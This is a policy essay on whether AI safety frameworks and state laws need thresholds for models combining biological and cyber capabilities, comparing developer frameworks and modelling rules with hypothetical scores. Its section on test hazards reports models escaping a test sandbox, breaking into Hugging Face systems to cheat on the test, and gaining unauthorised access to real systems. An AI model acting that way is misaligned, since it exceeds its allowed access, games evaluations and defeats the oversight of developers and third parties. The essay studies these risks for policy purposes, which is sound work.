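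California's definition also treats the two capabilities differently. It covers expert-level help with a weapon even if a person directs every step, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The cyber part would therefore not apply if a person used a model as a tool to weaken a biological safeguard, though the biological part could still apply if a model also gave expert-level help with the weapon.

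Neither state sets or prohibits a combined threshold. Anthropic lists publishing a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks among SB 53's key requirements. Under the statute, the framework should explain the developer's thresholds, which may have several tiers. A company could satisfy this provision with separate scales for biological and cyber risks, a combined scale, or both. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, while the company's compliance framework uses the statutory definition, so the term refers to different amounts of harm in the two documents.

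### Industry guidance and the missing rule

The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on thresholds covers only biosafety. The Forum also advises testing AI agents and biological tools together, which comes closer to addressing combined risks, but this advice sets no threshold tied to safeguards.

The lack of a rule on combined biological and cyber capabilities is only weak evidence that developers have considered the combination and found it unimportant, because their frameworks leave out a great deal else. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic and Google have since published new versions, so their scores are out of date.

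The table compares the texts. "Separate tiers" refers to biological and cyber capabilities.

| Document | Date | Separate tiers | Rule on combinations | Duty to assess overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Yes, three for each | None for this pair | None in the public text |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Yes, two for each | None for this pair | No separate duty |
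| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | April 2026 | Yes | None for this pair; safeguards set level by level | No separate duty |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | July 2026 | Two for chemical and biological weapons, none for cyber | None for this pair | Yes, in each Risk Report; no method given |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Yes, set by each developer | Risk sources may act "in combination"; no threshold | Yes; term undefined |
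| California, SB 53 | In force January 2026 | Left to developers | None; harm counted per incident | Catastrophic risk only |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force January 2027 | Left to developers | None; harm counted per incident | Catastrophic risk only |

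## Should thresholds be set for the combination?

No major safety framework or law has a rule for models that combine biological and cyber capabilities. Developers could add any of three rules, each of which could be called a "conjunctive threshold". The first would replace the existing thresholds with one that requires both capabilities, which would weaken protection. The second would add lower thresholds for models with moderate ability in both fields, which would close a gap, though perhaps only briefly. The third would add an extra tier of safeguards for models already rated high in both, and it is the only one that would change anything for those models. The evidence of an interaction is too limited to show where such a threshold should be set, and developers could get much of the benefit by stating what their biological risk estimates assume about computer security.

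No prominent publication appears to propose a threshold for combined biological and cyber capabilities. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, recommending that developers evaluate how capabilities interact and set thresholds with a margin of safety. The three rules and all the scores that follow were constructed for analysis and are not anyone's published policy.

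### Three rules with the same name

A replacement threshold would remove the separate thresholds for biology and cyber and require safeguards only for models that are strong in both. Lower combined thresholds would keep the separate ones and add a rule for models that reach a more modest level in both. An extra tier would also keep the separate thresholds, but would require stronger safeguards for any model that had crossed both.

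Lower bars and an extra tier would affect different stages of a developer's decision. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes "enabling capability thresholds", which identify abilities that could allow extreme harm without further safeguards, from thresholds for deciding whether a model with its safeguards in place is safe enough to train further or release. Lower bars for combined capabilities would mean that more models cross the first kind of threshold, while an extra tier would raise the standard that some of them must meet before release.

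Suppose a developer scores each capability from 0 to 10, with separate thresholds of 7 and combined thresholds of 5. The table shows what four models would need under each rule, with the biology score first.

| Model | Separate thresholds only | Replacement threshold (both at 7) | Separate thresholds plus combined bars at 5 | Separate thresholds plus extra tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 3) | Biological safeguards | Nothing | Biological safeguards | Biological safeguards |
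| (3, 8) | Cyber safeguards | Nothing | Cyber safeguards | Cyber safeguards |
| (6, 6) | Nothing | Nothing | Whatever the combined rule requires | Nothing |
| (8, 8) | Both sets | Both sets | Both sets | Both sets and something more |

Only the last model meets the replacement threshold. This threshold would let a developer release a model with a biology score of 8 and no biological safeguards because the model was poor at breaking into computers. A risk score that multiplies the two capabilities has the same fault, since a model with 10 for biology and 0 for cyber would score zero. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a combination of factors can worsen the consequences even if not every factor is necessary, and that multiplying factors must be justified for each pathway to harm. Multiplying is not justified here because biological misuse does not require a cyberattack.

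The separate thresholds miss only the (6, 6) model, and adding the lower combined bars catches all four. But the combined bars make no difference to the (8, 8) model, which already needs both sets of safeguards. OpenAI has rated at least one general model "High" in both domains, so for some current models, the extra tier is the only one of these rules still worth debating.

### Where the lower bars should go

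Whether a bar of 5 is sensible depends on how fast danger rises with capability. Suppose the developer chose 7 because a score of 7 in either domain adds 10 units of expected harm, and each point below 7 halves the harm. The (6, 6) model then adds 5 units in each domain, or 10 in total, even if its capabilities do not interact. A model at (5, 5) adds 5 units in total. The interaction would have to add another 5, as much as the two capabilities add separately, for the model to be as dangerous as one that scores 7 in a single domain.

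If each point below 7 instead cut the harm to a tenth, the (5, 5) model would add 0.2 units, so the interaction would have to contribute 9.8 units, 49 times the separate harm. Nobody has measured how steeply harm rises or how large the interaction is, so any number would be a guess.

Using the same threshold for both domains is also hard to justify, because a score of 6 in biology may not be as worrying as a 6 in cyber. Raman and colleagues suggest that developers might draw a firm line earlier for biological and similar weapons, because physical defences are often slower and more expensive than software repairs. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* adds that dangerous biological capability will probably emerge along a spectrum rather than at one clear line.

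Uncertainty about where to set the thresholds matters less if crossing them leads only to more testing. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, an example policy for developers that trail the leading companies, uses "pre-hazard thresholds" of this kind. A model that scores well below them on cheap tests can skip the more thorough ones. Raman and colleagues similarly want small gains in capability to prompt a closer look, but not to count as intolerable in themselves.

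Some developers already act before a model crosses a higher threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* describes how Anthropic introduced protective measures in response to its Mythos and Fable 5 models, although it judged that they met only the lower of its two biological thresholds. The essay argues for intermediate warning levels so that outsiders can follow such decisions. Lower combined thresholds could help outsiders in the same way when a model is moderately strong in two fields.

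### What separate assessments can miss

The best argument for a combined rule is that estimates of residual biological risk depend on computer security. In February 2026 Anthropic judged its models' contribution to catastrophic chemical and biological risk "very low but not negligible". That judgement relied on filters that block dangerous answers, checks on customers exempt from the filters, and protection against theft of the model's weights. One life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users also had them, not counting government customers on classified networks.

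Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked access keys, especially those of exempt organisations, so it recognises that a breach at a customer could defeat a biological safeguard. It also believes that most attackers would find its weights difficult to steal, but excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that judgement. If AI gives ordinary criminals some of the skill that only states used to have, that exception would cover more people. Anthropic withheld parts of the assessment for public safety, so it may already have considered this.

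An estimate of biological risk can depend on a model's cyber capability. Suppose an estimate of 1 unit of biological harm assumes that safeguards fail 5% of the time. If better cyber capability raises the failure rate to 20%, the estimate should rise to 4 units, even though the model's biological capability hasn't changed. A developer that reviews biological risk only when biological scores change could keep using the old estimate.

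Assumptions about digital safeguards can also be wrong for simpler reasons. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that its biological filters had not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, far more than the few hundred ordinary exemptions in the February report, which appeared while the gap was still open. The episode is good evidence that a risk estimate can depend on a safeguard that is not fully in place. But it did not involve a cyberattack, and checking whether the filters were running would have been a more direct remedy than a conjunctive threshold.

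Granting access one domain at a time raises a different problem. OpenAI has a programme that gives verified users more help with cybersecurity, and Anthropic vets people for exemptions from its biological filters. An organisation could have good reasons for each kind of access, and two reviewers could each approve one without considering what the organisation could do with both. Since November 2025, Anthropic's criteria have included whether an organisation's activities or planned use could substantially increase overall harm. A reviewer could consider the combination under that wording, though the published description does not mention cyber access.

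Writing a rule in advance would also reduce improvisation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that decisions may become more ad hoc without predefined thresholds. In a recent example from SecureBio, the US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from its Fable model after officials became worried that users could get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide, and the department later lifted its restrictions. A sudden discovery about combined biological and cyber capabilities could be harder to handle because the government's specialists in the two fields mostly work in different agencies.

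The Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence* argues more broadly that policy experts have usually studied each technology in isolation and assumed that threats interact little. This is a fair criticism of how people have divided the work, but it does not show that biological and cyber threats interact strongly.

### Would a combined rule be redundant?

A developer may already apply its strongest safeguards to a model that has crossed both the biological and cyber thresholds, and the same people may already review both risks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes an internal group that reads the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the residual risk and advises the company's leaders on whether to release the model. That group could notice an interaction between the two risks without a special rule for the combination.

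The lower bars might also be useful only for a short time. SecureBio describes biological and cyber capabilities as related and expects biology to follow the same course as cyber. If a developer's models gained one point in each domain every three months, they would go from 5 to 7 in both within six months. After that, the separate thresholds would apply anyway.

But a group that reads two reports may not ask how one affects the other, and two strong sets of safeguards can share a weakness. An extra tier would be redundant only if it required nothing new. It could require the developer to check whether its biological safeguards would withstand an attacker with the model's level of cyber skill. It could also require at least one biological safeguard that shares no software or staff accounts with the others.

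An extra tier could also harm defenders. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that policy should avoid restricting cyber-capable models too heavily and let defenders use them before attackers do. Approving users for each domain separately would limit this harm, because the (8, 8) model would behave more like a (3, 8) model for a hospital's security team. This approach would work only as well as the block on biological help.

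### Weak evidence and the cost of testing

No published experiment has measured how much biological and cyber capabilities add to each other. A sceptic can reasonably object that setting a threshold without this evidence might delay useful models without any benefit. The Frontier Model Forum usually answers that rules such as "if a model can do this, then we will do that" are especially valuable for risks that have not yet materialised. That is a good reason to plan ahead, but it applies to almost any imaginable risk, so it isn't a reason to prioritise this one.

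The evidence needed to justify a rule depends on what the rule does. Suppose testing for an interaction uses resources worth 1 unit and, if the interaction is real, leads the developer to prevent 50 units of harm. The test is worth running if the chance of a real interaction is above 2%. If withholding the model prevents the same harm but loses 20 units of benefits, it is worthwhile only if that chance is above 40%. On present evidence, a combined rule that triggers a test is much easier to defend than one that blocks a release.

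Even a test could be expensive. A human trial might need more than a thousand participants to detect a moderate interaction, and the result could be out of date before it was published. Raman and colleagues describe a cheaper sequence for single capabilities, in which developers run standard question sets first and bring in experts for intensive testing only if a model scores highly. The same approach could work for combinations, with AI agents doing short, harmless tasks before anyone recruits volunteers. A small developer whose models fall below either cutoff would have nothing extra to do.

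### The hazard of the tests themselves

Tests of dangerous capabilities can cause the kind of harm they are meant to prevent. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a faulty setup at an outside testing company. The models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards for the test.

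A combined test might require the developer to switch off the biological safeguards as well. A model that escaped during such a test would have both capabilities without either set of safeguards. Researchers can avoid much of this danger by using harmless biological tasks on disconnected computers, though they would learn less about real misuse. CSIS accepts a similar trade-off, arguing that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real conditions and, after the recent containment failures, should not try to.

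The results would also be sensitive, because a finding that two capabilities work well together could encourage someone to combine them. Publishing success rates without the tasks would reduce this problem but not remove it. Reliable containment should therefore be in place before any rule makes combined tests routine.

### Too many pairs, and people with two models

A threshold for biology and cyber combined would lead to demands for thresholds for other combinations. The four risks named in the EU Code form six pairs. The eight risk categories that Raman and colleagues consider form 28, and the 14 model capabilities that the Code lists as possible sources of risk form 91. Combinations of three or more would add many more. A developer that tried to test every combination would have little time to test any of them well.

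In most of these pairs, neither risk has an obvious way of making the other worse, so developers could choose the pairs with a credible mechanism. Cyber capability deserves particular attention because so many safeguards run on software, and it appears in three of the six pairs among the Code's named risks. Its pairing with loss of control may be worth examining before its pairing with biology. CSIS describes the Hugging Face incident as a case of dangerous capabilities and loss of control "multiplying risk". That is more direct evidence for a threshold on that first pair than anyone has produced for cyber and biology.

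A conjunctive threshold also misses the risk from combining separate models, and better numbers cannot fix this. Someone who uses the (8, 3) model for biology and the (3, 8) model for cyber gets strong help in both fields, but neither model would trigger the lower bars or the extra tier. Raman and colleagues warn that testing models individually may understate the risk when models interact. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) likewise argues that analysts often need to study the "human–machine ecosystem", meaning the people and organisations that use a model as well as the model itself.

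A company could apply a combined rule across all its own products, but not to a competitor's model or one that people have already downloaded. The rule would mainly address the added danger of having both capabilities in one model, and that danger may be small.

### Other ways to manage the combination

Developers and governments have at least four alternatives, and only physical and institutional safeguards would work regardless of which models someone used.

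| Alternative | Would it cover a person using two companies' models? | Who would have to act? |
|---|---|---|
| A judgement of overall risk | Only if the developer considers what other models add | Developers |
| Safety cases that state their assumptions | Only if the assumptions mention other models | Developers and outside reviewers |
| One review for access to both domains | No, unless companies share information | Developers |
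| Physical and institutional safeguards | Yes | Governments, suppliers, laboratories and hospitals |

An overall judgement deals most directly with harm, which is what people care about. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk and suggests that limits on risk can help developers set capability thresholds. In principle, a developer could choose the total harm it would accept, estimate how the biological and cyber capabilities interact, and work back to the capability scores at which it must act. But it would first have to express its tolerance in numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one policy 0% on this criterion because the policy referred only to threats to national security and large-scale risks to public safety.

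*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson et al., 2026) explores structuring such estimates with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the ones leading to it. The paper concerns cyber risk, but the same method could represent a biological safeguard that depends on computer security. Suppose the safeguard fails 10% of the time against ordinary attackers and 30% of the time against attackers with strong AI help. If half of all attackers have that help, the overall failure rate is 20%, twice the 10% that a separate biological assessment might use. Drawing the network makes this dependence explicit, but the data needed to estimate the probabilities would still be missing.

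A less ambitious option is to set thresholds by outcome. The Frontier Model Forum describes an approach in which a developer lists the outcomes it considers intolerable and the scenarios that could produce them, then tests whether its model would uniquely enable any of those scenarios. The list could include scenarios that require both biological and cyber capabilities, so the developer would not need a special rule for the combination.

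### Safety cases that state what they assume

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could write one for cyber capability. The developer breaks the main claim into narrower ones until evidence such as test results can support each one. The template also lists "defeaters", reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence.

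The template treats cyber risk as one part of a larger case that also covers biological and other risks. That case includes a top-level claim that this division is adequate. For the claim to be true, the developer must have identified every major kind of risk, and the individually acceptable risks must not add up to an unacceptable total. Goemans and colleagues leave the proof of this claim outside the scope of their template and expect developers to rely on assessments by third parties, including governments. They also warn that adding up scores from different sets of tests can misrepresent what a model can do, because of interaction effects.

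A combined biological and cyber risk could go unnoticed in a safety case's assumptions, and a written case gives reviewers something specific to challenge. For example, a biological safety case might state that it assumes no unauthorised person can use an exempt account. The developer would then have to cite evidence about current cyber capabilities and reopen the biological case whenever those capabilities rose substantially.

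Developers could start doing this under existing rules. The EU Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to tell the AI Office about the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for a model would no longer hold. OpenAI also commits to documenting such conditions. A large rise in cyber capability is an obvious one to include in a biological justification. It would also fit in Anthropic's risk reports. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists the three threat models in the August report as misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Of these, only the biological chapter could easily cover the dependence on computer security.

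The strength of a written argument still depends on its evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that covers automated research, using some unpublished material, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. This shows that an independent reviewer can find serious weaknesses in a developer's reasoning, although the finding does not concern biology. Without the review, readers might have assumed the argument was sound because it was detailed.

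Long arguments also become less certain with each step. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could assign a probability to each claim and carry it through the whole case. If a case depends on four independent claims and the developer is 90% confident in each, it should be only about 66% confident that all four are true. That calculation does not include any unstated assumption about computer security.

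### Joint access reviews and safeguards outside the model

A single review for people who want both kinds of restricted access would take little work. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 2,000 have restricted biological access and 20,000 have restricted cyber access. If the two groups were unrelated, about 40 people would have both. The number would probably be higher, because large companies and government laboratories have reasons to apply for both, but a small team could still examine several hundred cases. The team could ask whether the same person needs both capabilities, whether they need them at the same time, and how well the organisation protects its accounts.

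For access that nobody assesses as a whole, such a review is a better response than a threshold based on the model's scores because it looks at the people who will have both capabilities. It would work best if companies could share information about applicants, since an applicant might get biological access from one company and cyber access from another. SecureBio wants a national standard to replace companies' differing policies on advanced biological access, and that standard could include a question about cyber access. FAS's *Converging Risks* calls for government agencies to coordinate across domains and develop the ability to verify AI companies' claims themselves.

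These measures would do little about models that anyone can download. Safeguards outside the model would help more, because someone with harmful intentions still needs materials, equipment or a vulnerable target. CSIS recommends protecting whichever barrier AI is weakening in each field, for example by screening DNA orders and customers and controlling access to highly capable cyber models. The Frontier Model Forum also favours DNA screening and other checks later in the process, since the protections inside biological tools may not hold against AI agents.

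These safeguards help against biological misuse even if the interaction with cyber capability turns out to be negligible. They still depend partly on software, but a supplier can reduce that dependence by having people review the most sensitive orders, and a hospital can reduce it by practising how to work without its computers. Both measures cost money every year, which the suppliers and hospitals would have to pay unless governments or AI developers contributed.
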